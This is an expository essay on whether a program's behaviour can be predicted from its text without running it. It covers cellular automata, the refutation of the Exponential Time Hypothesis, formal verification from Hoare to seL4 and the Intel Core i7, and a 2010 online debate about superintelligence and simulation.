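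The lack of such a proof isn't much evidence that a shortcut exists, because it is hard to prove that even very simple tasks require a minimum amount of computation. One such task is checking whether a list contains the same item twice. For decades, nobody could prove that the number of logic gates needed for this or any similarly simple task must grow faster than the length of the input, *n*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that a proof appeared in November 2026 as an intermediate step in an AI-written OpenAI paper about matrix multiplication, where the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it. Even this proof only raises the minimum from about *n* gates to *n*(log *n*)^*a*, for some positive constant *a*.

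More is known about Rule 110, under which a cell turns black if it or its right neighbour was black, unless it and both its neighbours all were. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that it can do so without an enormous slowdown, which makes predicting it P-complete. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length. A P-complete problem is one of the hardest in P to speed up by dividing the work among many processors. If many processors could predict Rule 110 very quickly, they could solve every problem in P very quickly, and most experts think they can't. But a method that works mostly one step at a time could still take far fewer steps than a simulation.

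### Skipping repetition and detail

Even a system that can carry out any computation may be easy to predict from many of its starting points. One example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. One can build any computer inside it, so by the hierarchy theorem no shortcut works for all starting patterns. But in 1984 Bill Gosper published an algorithm, now called Hashlife, that can advance some patterns trillions of steps in seconds.

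Hashlife relies on the fact that a cell can affect only its immediate neighbours in one step. The contents of an 8-by-8 square therefore determine its central 4-by-4 square two steps later, and those of a 16-by-16 square determine its central 8-by-8 square four steps later. Hashlife works out the future of each small square once, stores it, and looks it up whenever the same arrangement recurs, at any place or time. It builds the futures of large squares from those of smaller ones, and doubling the size of a square doubles the number of steps it can jump.

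Hashlife works very well for a pattern such as a glider gun, which sends out a small moving shape every 30 steps, because after a while hardly any new arrangements appear. In a disorderly pattern, squares seldom repeat, and Hashlife can be slower than a plain simulation. The algorithm falls somewhere between running a program and reasoning about it. It carries out the program's steps, but only once for each distinct situation, and its results are exact.

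Another way to save work is to ask for less detail. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2004) divided the cells of an automaton into blocks, gave each block a single colour according to its contents, and looked for a simpler rule that correctly predicts the colours of the blocks. Under Rule 146, for example, a cell becomes black if it and both neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. The rule's patterns look irregular, but it is easy to predict whether a given block of three cells will be completely black. Going through the cases shows that this happens exactly when the five cells centred on the block were all black one step earlier, which requires seven black cells the step before that, and so on. To know whether the block will be completely black after a million steps, we only have to check whether the 2,000,003 cells centred on it in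 the starting row are all black.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplifications of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules, including Rule 110 but not Rule 30. A system can therefore be irreducible in full detail and still have features that are easy to predict. This supports rhollerith's view that someone interested in a program needs only a short list of its properties, but the predictable features may not be the ones on the list. For Rule 146, the simplification quickly predicts the behavior of solid black blocks, which hardly ever occur, but not that of the irregular patterns that cover most of the row.

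### What a program's text reveals

Before giving people a program, programmers sometimes use an obfuscator to rewrite it so that it gives the same results but its code is hard to understand. Ideally, the new code would reveal nothing that people couldn't learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

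Barak and colleagues' proof uses two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, each hundreds of digits long. A program *C* prints *b* if its input is *a*, and 0 for any other input. A program *E* takes another program's text, runs that program on *a* for a limited number of steps, and prints 1 if the result is *b* and 0 if it isn't. Somebody who can only run *C* has no realistic chance of guessing *a*, so they will see only zeros and can't distinguish *C* from a program that always prints 0. Somebody who has *C*'s text can give it to *E*, which prints 1. This works however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled both programs, because they still give the same results. Barak and colleagues then combined *C* and *E* into one program, whose text always reveals something that no feasible number of runs would.

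This doesn't conflict with the theorem of Hoyrup and Rojas that a program's text adds almost nothing to a full description of its output, since nobody could get a full description of *C* by running it. When the number of runs is limited, someone can learn much more from the text than from the runs. It is less clear that this helps rhollerith, because the person with the text learns the secret fact by running *E* with the text as an input, which someone without the text could not have supplied.

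Other programs can be easy to read, yet it is still hard to work out which inputs produce a given result. A login program typically scrambles the password a user types and compares the result with a stored value. The scrambling is easy to do and, as far as anyone knows, hard to undo. A reader can understand what the program does but still has to try one candidate after another to find a password it accepts. Cryptographers have hidden backdoors in neural networks in a related way. The security of all such schemes rests on unproved assumptions, which a superintelligence might find to be false.

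### Searching all inputs with one formula

Engineers often have to look for rare inputs, such as passwords, that make a program do something unusual. Suppose a program takes an *m*-bit input and must never do a certain forbidden thing within *t* steps. Someone who can only run the program may need 2^*m* runs to be sure it never does.

One can instead describe every possible run of the program in one logical formula. The formula has a variable, which can be true or false, for each bit of the unknown input and for each bit that the program computes along the way. Short conditions called clauses make sure that the computed bits are correct. If the program computes *z* as "*x* or *y*", for instance, three clauses are enough:

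- *z* or not *x*
- *z* or not *y*
- *x* or *y* or not *z*

All three clauses hold exactly when *z* has the right value. One more clause requires the forbidden result to occur. Some assignment of the variables then satisfies every clause if and only if some input leads to that result. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula with at most three variables in each clause can be satisfied.

Solving a formula that encodes a program saves no work when the input is known. The input's bits fix the values of the next bits, those fix the next, and solving the formula amounts to running the program. The method becomes useful when there are many possible inputs, because a contradiction among a few variables can rule out a huge number of them at once.

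The obvious way to solve 3-SAT with *n* variables is to try all 2^*n* combinations of true and false. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* greater than 0. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems came to depend on this conjecture, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had refuted it, and Anthropic soon published another refutation. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm on 16 October without human input. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow,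 gives the new running time as roughly 2^(*Kn* log log *n*/√log *n*), where *K* is a constant. For large enough *n*, the exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*. Both algorithms also count the combinations that satisfy the formula. For a program check, this count is the exact number of inputs that lead to the forbidden result, which one would otherwise have to estimate by sampling.

Applying this to programs took a further step, because the standard formula for a *t*-step run of a Turing machine has about *t* log *t* variables, so many that the new algorithm would be slower than trying everything. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, avoid this problem by dividing the run into short periods and the machine's tapes into blocks, so that the machine stays within one block of each tape during each period.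 They don't know in advance what order the machine will visit the blocks in, so they write a separate set of conditions for every possible order. Their method can then determine whether any sequence of unknown bits, read one per step, makes the machine accept within *t* steps. It takes about 2^(*Kt*/√log *t*) steps, again with some constant *K*.

They also point out that no such saving is possible in general if the machine may consult a random black box, a source of fixed random answers whose inside is hidden. So the saving must come from the inner workings of the computation, which someone who only fed the machine inputs and observed its answers could not use. In this respect the result supports rhollerith's position, because one method of reasoning from the program's text is faster than trying all the inputs for every program of this kind.

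### Subexponential but not fast

The saving is tiny at any realistic size. Leaving out constants and the log log term, the algorithm divides the exponent by √log *n*. With base-2 logarithms, *n* must reach 2¹⁰⁰ before the exponent falls to a tenth, and no one could store that many variables. The constants make the saving far smaller. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a formula must be before the guaranteed running time beats those of the best earlier algorithms. He estimated about 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables for Anthropic's algorithm, and his own improvements lowered this to 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. Both figures far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 2²⁶⁶.

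Better constants alone won't close this gap. Majdoddin, who wrote the paper with the help of Claude models, proved limits for a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's. In his model of how much computation they need, none of them can gain anything on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. OpenAI's main algorithm lies outside that class, but it tries every combination on formulas with fewer than 2 to the power of 10.9 billion variables. A quite different algorithm could still be fast at practical sizes, and it would be rash to rule that out so soon after two AI systems overturned a hypothesis that had stood for 27 years.

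Most of the results that relied on the hypothesis need only small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to an older, weaker assumption that Richard Stearns, who helped prove the hierarchy theorem, made with Harry Hunt in 1990. It is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above 0. The new algorithms don't come close to violating this, because √log *n* grows more slowly than any power of *n*. If the older assumption is true, checking a program for rare bad inputs still takes nearly as long in the worst case as people thought before October.

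Fortnow notes that the new algorithms bring no improvement for other well-known search problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, because translating these problems into 3-SAT requires too many variables. The algorithms also don't settle whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in computer science. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer, given the right evidence. A bounded program check is in NP because a single run on a bad input confirms that the input is bad. If P equalled NP, a computer could answer any such check in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of *t*, and one could find the password from the login program's text. Proving that running programs is unnecessary for this purpose would therefore settle the P versus NP question. Even if P equalled NP, the hierarchy theorem would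 still hold, and answering a question about a single run would in general still take about as long as the run.

All these limits concern the hardest cases, and a particular case can be much easier. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how researchers took until May 2004 to prove that no shorter one exists. The number of possible round trips has nearly 99,000 digits, so they can't have examined them one by one. Instead they proved higher and higher minimum lengths for any round trip, until the minimum matched the length of Helsgaun's. The proof required computation equivalent to about 85 years of work for a single computer of the time.

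## Proving programs and chips correct, 1967 to 2017

People who write useful programs rarely meet the hardest cases, because they usually have some reason to expect their programs to work. A superintelligence would have such reasons for its own designs. The method that rhollerith relied on turns these reasons into a proof that a program meets its specification. Computer scientists call this formal verification when a computer checks the proof, and they also use it on chip designs.

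### Statements that stay true

In 1949 Turing suggested that the programmer of a long program should write down definite statements that others could check one at a time, and that together imply the program is right. *Fifty years of Hoare's logic*, a survey of the field, begins with Turing and the computer scientist Robert Floyd. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) drew a program as a flowchart and attached a statement about the program's variables to each arrow. His method is to prove for each command that if the statement on the arrow leading in is true, the statement on the arrow leading out will be true after the command runs. If the first statement is true at the start, every later one must then be true whenever the program reaches it, however long the program runs.

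Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, turned this into rules for a program's text. He wrote *P* {*Q*} *R* to mean that if *P* is true before the program *Q* starts, *R* will be true when *Q* finishes, provided that it does finish. These are his main rules:

- The command *x* := *f* gives the variable *x* the value of *f*. For *R* to be true afterwards, *R* with *f* written in place of *x* must be true beforehand. For example, *x* > 5 is true after *x* := *x* + 1 if *x* + 1 > 5 was true before.
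- If *P* {*Q*₁} *S* and *S* {*Q*₂} *R*, then *P* {*Q*₁ followed by *Q*₂} *R*.
- If *P* is true before a loop starts and no pass through the loop makes it false, *P* is still true when the loop ends, and the condition for repeating the loop is false.

A statement that every pass through a loop preserves, like *P* in the last rule, is called an invariant.

Hoare held that one can in principle deduce from a program's text all its properties and all the consequences of executing it. That sounds like rhollerith's claim, but it leaves open how much effort the deduction takes. As with the logical formulas that describe every run of a program, deduction has little advantage over running the program on a single known input, unless one invariant covers many passes through a loop.

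### A loop that adds up a list

One of Floyd's examples was a program that adds up a list of numbers. Here is a version for a list *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ:

1. Set *s* to 0 and *i* to 0.
2. As long as *i* < *n*, add 1 to *i*, then add *a*ᵢ to *s*, and repeat.

The specification requires *s* to end up as the sum of the whole list. The invariant is that *s* is the sum of the first *i* numbers and *i* is at most *n*. It is true at the start, when *s* and *i* are both 0, because the sum of no numbers is 0. If it is true before a pass through the loop, it is also true afterward. The loop makes another pass only if *i* is less than *n*, so *i* is still at most *n* after growing by 1. The program then adds the *i*th number to *s*, which makes *s* the sum of the first *i* numbers again. When the loop ends, *i* is no longer less than *n*, so it must equal *n*, and *s* is the sum of the whole list.

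We still have to show that the loop ends, which cannot be proved with Hoare's original rules. Floyd proved that loops end by finding a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. One such quantity here is *n* − *i*, a whole number that starts at *n*, drops by 1 with each pass and never goes below 0, so the loop ends after exactly *n* passes.

The proof guarantees, without anyone running the program, that its answer is the sum of the numbers in the list, however long the list is. But somebody still has to add 3, 5 and 9 to find out that the program prints 17 for that list.

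In the 1970s the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra taught programmers to develop a program and its proof together, using the proof to guide the program. To sum the list, a programmer would start with the desired result, that *s* is the sum of the first *n* numbers, and replace *n* with a variable *i* to get the invariant. Setting *s* and *i* to 0 makes the invariant true at the start. Each pass must then bring *i* closer to *n* and keep the invariant true, and the obvious way is to add the next number to *s* and 1 to *i*. With this method, the programmer never has to search for an invariant afterwards.

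Finding an invariant for somebody else's program can be very hard. Most of the busy beaver deciders, for instance, search for invariants that are sets of configurations, and all of them failed on a few five-state machines. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can find a proof for every correct program.

### A proved program that failed on large arrays

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the item, and repeating. A list of a billion entries takes only about 30 steps. Jon Bentley wrote a column on correct programs for *Communications of the ACM* in 1983. In his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, he proved a version of binary search correct and then tested it.

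The program nevertheless contained an error that went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, explained that he had made the same mistake in the standard library of the programming language Java, where it went undetected for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. Both versions find the middle position by adding the lowest and highest positions still being searched and dividing by 2. But a standard Java whole number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and larger sums wrap round to negative numbers. If the search has narrowed to positions 1,200,000,000 to 1,500,000,000, the computed sum is −1,594,967,296. Half of that is −797,483,648, which isn't a position in the list.

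The error can appear only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which according to Bloch were inconceivable in the 1980s. He concluded that proving a program correct isn't enough and that one must test it too. But Bentley had tested his program, and nobody at the time could have run the test that mattered. His proof went wrong because it assumed that computers do ordinary arithmetic. (The proof about the list above makes the same assumption about *s*.)

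Hoare had dealt with this problem in 1969. He noted that when a result is too large, a computer may stop, keep the largest number it can represent, or wrap round, and that a proof that depends on one of these must state which. He left the choice open because, as he recalled in *Retrospective* (2009), he wanted his axioms to suit very different kinds of hardware. With wrap-round arithmetic, an attempt to prove binary search correct fails at the line that finds the middle, because nothing guarantees that the sum of the two indices is small enough. A more careful proof would therefore have exposed the error long before any run could, but people noticed it only because of a run.

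Bloch's fix for C and C++ was also faulty. Less than two years later, a reader pointed out that the C standard didn't guarantee it would work. One can find this fault by reading the standard, but perhaps not by running the code, because the code may happen to work on a particular machine.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Long before this, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) had argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs of programs could never be convincing. In their view, mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read its proof, retold it, used it and connected it with other work. Even then mathematicians can be wrong, as with an 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem that stood for eleven years before somebody found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues thought proofs of programs were so long and dull that nobody would read them. They imagined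 a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof, and considered fully automatic verifiers out of the question.

They also doubted that real programs have specifications one could prove anything about. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, used more than 3,000 rates of pay. Specifications can change daily, and a proof might be useless for a program that differs in a single line. Finally, no proof can show that a formal specification is the right one, because what people want from a program is informal.

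The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later complained that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had compared sensible engineering without any verification to a version of verification that only its most naive supporters defended, though he admitted that there were quite a few of these. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) replied more fully in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, pointing out that computers are good at checking whether each step of a proof follows the rules. Programmers also trust the machine code that a compiler produces, although nobody reads it. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the case against automatic verifiers doesn't apply to a computer that checks proofs written by people.

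The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines for each line of code it covered. People wrote the proof by hand and a computer checked it. According to seL4's own history, the researchers filled the last gap in the proof on 29 July 2009. Klein (2009) wrote that the result made it possible to predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation.

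The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and programming, and the proof accounted for about 20 of them. Much of that time went into new research and tools. Testing the kernel in 2009 would have taken far less work than proving it correct, but no amount of testing could have covered every situation. AI models have since begun to write such proofs much faster.

Machine checking does not resolve the objection about informal wishes. Asperti and colleagues accept that people must always judge informally whether the specification says what they want. Testers face this problem too, since they must know what the right output is. But running a program can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to include in the specification, which a proof would not cover.

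### From the Pentium to the Core i7

Chip makers had stronger reasons than most programmers to pay for proofs, because they can't easily correct a chip after selling it. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely traced some wrong results to his computer's Pentium, then Intel's newest processor. The chip divided numbers using a lookup table that was missing five entries. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, for example, it gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that only one in 9 billion random divisions would go wrong, so ordinary tests were unlikely to catch the error. The company set aside $475 million, mostly to replace chips.

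Intel's researchers then verified the floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic with fractional numbers) of the next processor, the Pentium Pro. Intel's engineers used proof more widely on the Core i7, the company's leading processor in 2009. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009) report that proof became the main way of checking the part of each core that carries out calculations, which implements more than 2,700 elementary instructions.

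Testing cannot cover every case, because a single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible pairs of inputs. Simulation is also slow. A simulation of the full chip completed two or three clock cycles per second, while the finished chip completed 2.66 billion. Before the first chips existed, a large server farm simulated no more than a few minutes of one real processor's running time in total.

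The engineers used symbolic simulation. They fed the circuit variables instead of particular 0s and 1s, and a computer worked out a formula for each wire. If the inputs of an AND gate are *a* and *b*, its output is "*a* and *b*", which covers all four cases at once. When formulas became too large, the computer could replace one of them with "unknown". If the desired result still followed, it held whatever the unknown value was. Otherwise, the engineers had to try something else. For parts of the circuit whose behaviour depended on what had happened earlier, they supplied about 800 invariants. Symbolic simulation follows a design's steps, as a run does, but not for any particular input, so it counts as reasoning without running. rhollerith's prediction that nobody will "bother" to simulate a design fits this technique only if simulation means working through particular cases.

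The project took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working at a time, about as many as a normal testing team for such a part or slightly more. The project also partly answered De Millo and colleagues' worry about programs that change. As the design changed, the engineers repeated some of the proofs every night and all of the proofs every week. This took a fraction of the computing that the usual simulations would have needed.

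The engineers still used simulation. They dropped the most laborious kind, which uses random inputs to try to reach every interesting situation, but they simulated the calculating part extensively in the early stages and did a moderate amount of stress testing. They also used simulation where proofs were late. Simulations of the full chip continued, and the engineers used them to check what their proofs assumed about the rest of the chip. Many of these assumptions needed correction.

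Five errors got past the proofs. Full-chip simulation caught two, and the other three reached the first physical chips, fewer than from any other major part of the processor. In three cases the formal specification was wrong, and in the other two the engineers had not yet finished the relevant proofs. One of the wrong specifications came from an earlier project, as did the faulty design, so the two matched. Another error was in the rules for communication between two parts of the chip. The design followed the rules, but the rules did not produce the intended result.

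### The program and the machine

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification could not work even in principle. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. In his view, we can prove theorems about algorithms, but we can learn what a machine will do only from experience, so no proof can guarantee it.

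Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, replied that all applied mathematics has this limitation. A proof is about a mathematical model, and its conclusion holds for the real thing to the extent that the model fits. Models of computers can fit unusually well because people designed the machines and know how they work. Engineers can also bring the model closer to the machine. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes a later proof that seL4's machine code correctly implements its C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. Hoare had foreseen that proofs might eventually cover the compiler and the circuits too, leaving only the reliability of the electronics in doubt.

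Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification lets us abandon testing completely. rhollerith's prediction comes close to that claim. But Fetzer's argument doesn't support simulation, because a simulator also contains a model of the machine and can't reveal anything the model leaves out. Only a run on physical hardware can do that. Kaivola and colleagues call tests of the first chips the ultimate reality check, since designers can't always model every electrical effect accurately beforehand. However, these tests mainly provide information about the hardware, not the program, and they cover only the chips and conditions that the engineers try.

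Paulson also asked Gerwin Klein, who led the proof of seL4, what his colleagues still test. They test code and configurations that the proof doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, how it works with other software, and whether its interface is what they intended, which is a test of the specification.

### Looking for bugs in verified software

Researchers have also run verified programs to check the proofs. One such program is CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the original program requires. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah published a study in which they generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, and compared the results. If two compilers disagreed, at least one was wrong.

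The Utah group found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in the compilers it tested. It found some in CompCert too, but Paulson notes that they were in unverified parts. Other compilers had many bugs in the stage that makes code more efficient. CompCert's version of that stage was verified, and the group found no wrong translations there in about six years of processor time.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, which keep several computers in agreement even if some fail. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code. For example, a system might use the network or store files, and the operating system wouldn't behave as the proof assumed. Other bugs were in the specifications and the verification tools. They found none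 in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement.

In both studies, the runs uncovered errors in the proofs' assumptions. A superintelligence could avoid many of these by extending its proofs to neighbouring code, such as the operating system. It would still need to know how users, networks and disks behave, which it can't deduce from the program's text.

### Programs the size of a mind

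In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) considered whether anyone could verify a program as complicated as a human mind, and tried to estimate how large it would be. He supposed that a person sleeps a third of the time, learns something new every waking minute for 70 years, and forgets nine tenths of it, which leaves over two million memories. Adding words, general knowledge, goals and the patterns needed for seeing, hearing and moving, he arrived at about three million items, each of which might take up many lines of code.

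At the time, proofs in Dijkstra's style had covered programs of at most a few hundred lines. Cherniak argued that a proof for a program of this size would be so unmanageable that it would be no more trustworthy than the program. Machine checking has weakened this argument, and he was writing about what is feasible for humans, so size alone might not stop a superintelligence.

His other argument, which doesn't depend on size, is that a mind has to make decisions quickly, so it must use shortcuts that are sometimes wrong. One therefore can't prove that such a program always gives the right answer. At most, one could hope to prove that it is right often enough in the situations that matter, but nobody can say precisely which situations those are, or how often is enough, without describing a large part of human life and its purposes.

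Cherniak saw that testers have this problem too, because they have to choose which situations to try. But a tester can begin with a few actual cases before anyone has defined the whole range. He gave an example from a field whose goals are much clearer than a mind's. Richard Karp and Michael Luby mathematically analyzed their methods for estimating the reliability of networks, then ended their paper with the results of running the algorithm on six examples.

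## The 2010 dispute over whether simulation would become obsolete

rhollerith's confidence came from studying the work of Floyd, Hoare and Dijkstra. If people could already develop a program together with a proof that it works, he reasoned, a superintelligence could do so for everything it built. jacob_cannell, a software engineer, came to the question from a theory of ideal intelligence. They argued in the comments under his post *Dreams of AIXI*.

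### AIXI and the claim that intelligence is simulation

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a definition of a perfectly rational agent in an unknown world. In each round, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every program that would have produced the observations and rewards it has received so far, given its past actions. It treats each program as a hypothesis about the world and gives a program of *L* bits a weight of 2^(−*L*), so every extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then works out the future rewards each program would produce under each course of action, averages them by weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

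Taken literally, this means running an unlimited number of simulated worlds to choose one action. No computer can do this, partly because some of the programs that simulate these worlds never produce another observation, and no algorithm can always identify which ones.

jacob_cannell nevertheless expected minds to come closer to this ideal as they improve, which is why he predicted so many simulated worlds with conscious inhabitants. The first advanced civilisation in our galaxy, for instance, would simulate the future of other planets that have life on them, to decide whether to intervene there.

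This treats a definition as a method. AIXI's definition involves running programs, but any procedure that picked the same actions would be just as intelligent by this standard, whether or not it ran them. Similarly, a number can be defined as the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to a million but calculated with a formula instead of by adding them all up. Hutter's computable variant, AIXItl, which jacob_cannell cited as still optimal, doesn't have to simulate worlds either. It searches for proofs that a program for choosing actions never overestimates its own future reward. In each round it runs every program that has such a proof, up to a fixed length and running time, and follows the one with the highest estimate. These programs can choose actions by any method. AIXItl is still far too slow to be practical, because the number of programs to run doubles with each extra bit of permitted length.

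AIXI's optimality also depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) points out that AIXI is the most intelligent agent if one measures intelligence with the same machine that AIXI uses for its programs. With another machine, the programs have different lengths and the ideal agent may act differently.

jacob_cannell didn't expect anyone to use AIXI itself. He expected approximations, ranging from detailed physical simulations to statistical methods that learn from data, and he counted all of them as simulation, along with human thought. rhollerith used the word more narrowly. He gave statistical machine learning as an example of the techniques that had made simulation less important, because it doesn't simulate anything. So they were partly arguing about a word. If learned prediction counts as simulation, it is nearly true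 by definition that intelligence is simulation, but that gives no reason to expect conscious inhabitants. For that, the simulations would have to follow a mind's workings in some detail, and rhollerith denied that advanced minds would need such simulations.

### What rhollerith expected instead

The exchange began when jacob_cannell wrote that the only way to know fully what a program will do from a given memory state is to simulate the whole thing. rhollerith answered that an intelligent agent will hardly ever need to know that much, because it cares about only a few of the program's properties. For a chess program, the agent probably cares only that the program doesn't keep making illegal moves and that it wins or draws as many games as possible.

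A programmer can prove that a chess program makes only legal moves, because the rules are short and precise. Proving how often it wins is much harder. The win rate depends on the program's opponents, and chess programmers measure it by having different versions play thousands of games. Even a single property can be too hard to prove, as Antihydra shows.

rhollerith thought that designers would avoid such cases. He accepted that some quite simple Turing machines defy explanation, but nobody who wants to understand a design would choose one. He could choose a program that always halts, or one that sorts its input, adds up a list of numbers or finds the zeros of a polynomial, and know that he had succeeded without running it. (Even here, the specification needs some care. The zeros of *x*² − 2 have infinitely many decimals, so a program that prints decimals can only approximate them.)

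This is a good reply to the halting theorem, which jacob_cannell had cited, but it works only for programs that somebody chose because they were easy to understand. rhollerith extended his claim to any program that a superintelligence "happens on", even in executable form, and the people who wrote such programs may have had other priorities. jacob_cannell's view of AI makes this problem worse. He expected AI systems to acquire their knowledge and goals through experience, as children do, with programmers supplying little more than the learning algorithm. Nobody would then design the finished system in detail, so nobody could choose a design that is easy to understand.

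rhollerith expected a superintelligence to predict agents using causal models, which represent what influences what. Somebody who knows that a chess program tries to win pieces can predict, without following its calculations, that it will usually take an undefended queen. Such a model predicts only the relevant features of an agent's behaviour.

rhollerith didn't estimate how accurate these predictions would be or how much computation they would take. Yudkowsky, in *Mindcrime*, describes how models change as people demand more accuracy from them. A very rough model of an aircraft might contain only its approximate shape, its mass and the power of its engines. A model good enough for engineering has to include the flow of air over the wings and the forces on the fan blades. As the predictions improve, the calculations may look more and more like a detailed simulation of the aircraft in flight.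 If so, a causal model can replace a simulation only when a fairly rough prediction is enough.

rhollerith did not expect human designers to change their ways. He put the probability at about 0.9 that running programs and simulating designs would remain in heavy use for as long as civilisation relies on human designers, because human minds are poorly suited to proofs. When jacob_cannell suggested that he start a company if he had a much better method, rhollerith replied that he wouldn't even invest in one.

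Because rhollerith's forecast is about superintelligence, most evidence about current practice doesn't count against it. For example, jacob_cannell objected that verifying large programs had been astronomically expensive, but the expense was mostly human labour. However, rhollerith also had little direct evidence for the forecast. He was extrapolating from proofs about programs of at most a few thousand lines to every design, however complicated.

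### Chips, aircraft and a rival's chess program

rhollerith agreed with jacob_cannell that no general shortcut exists, and apart from small savings the time hierarchy theorem supports them both. But that limit applies only to a method that must handle every program. A particular program may still have a shortcut, as Rivest's puzzle did for anyone who knew the secret primes.

jacob_cannell's other arguments came from engineering. Anyone who builds a graphics chip with 3 billion transistors, he wrote, needs to know exactly how it works, has to simulate it in detail, and eventually has to build it. He also held that a perfect simulation of a physical system takes a quantum computer with at least as many qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) as the system itself, and at least as much time and energy.

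No such computer existed in 2010, yet companies were already selling chips of that size. Their designers must have worked without a perfect simulation, using models that left out nearly all the physical detail. jacob_cannell made a similar point elsewhere in the thread, saying that someone who understands a computer's architecture can reproduce what its software does without simulating any molecules. This is close to rhollerith's view that designers need only some of the facts.

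Designers may still have to run the simplified model. Intel's engineers had proofs about part of the Core i7 chip, but they still ran such a model of the full chip. jacob_cannell guessed that formal verification was a tool built on simulation. This is partly right for Intel's symbolic simulation, which follows a circuit's steps without using particular inputs.

His aircraft example is stronger, because physical systems often vary smoothly. A small change in speed or height usually causes only a small change in lift, so engineers can simulate a limited number of flight conditions and estimate what happens in between. They have to look more closely at stalls, where lift drops sharply. A program's behavior need not vary smoothly, as the error in Java's binary search showed. A few simulated flights can therefore reveal more about an aircraft than a few test runs can about a program.

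jacob_cannell eventually complained that rhollerith was talking past him, because formal verification deals with many inputs or all of them, which he considered "necessarily more expensive" than a single-run question. That would be true if the task were to work out the complete output for every input. But an all-inputs question can concern a single property, and the answer may take less work than one run. It took two lines to prove that *n*(*n* + 1) + 41 is always odd. The proof covers numbers with a trillion digits, and a computer would need trillions of steps to multiply two of those. rhollerith misread his opponent too. He kept asking why anyone would want to know a program's complete future behaviour, when jacob_cannell was asking about one case at a time.

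In one of jacob_cannell's examples, exact outputs do matter. He wrote that if he had a perfect simulation of rhollerith's chess program, he would need only a few more lines of code to make a strictly better one. He didn't give the details, but one way is to search for moves that beat the simulated program. Suppose each side has about 30 legal moves in every position. To look four moves ahead for each side, an ordinary program that skips nothing must consider 30⁸ sequences, or about 656 billion. A program with the simulation only has to try its own moves, because the simulation supplies the reply to each, which leaves 30⁴ sequences, or 810,000. This search needs the rival's exact replies, so it wouldn't be enough to know that the rival obeys the rules and usually wins.

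This takes about 838,000 runs of the copy. If the rival takes a minute per move, they would take more than a year and a half on one computer. The plan becomes unreliable if the rival makes random choices, and it can't produce a win if the rival plays perfectly. The new program also isn't better in every respect, since its winning line may depend on a mistake that other opponents wouldn't make. A superintelligence that was much better at chess would win without the copy, so the copy is most useful against an opponent of similar strength.

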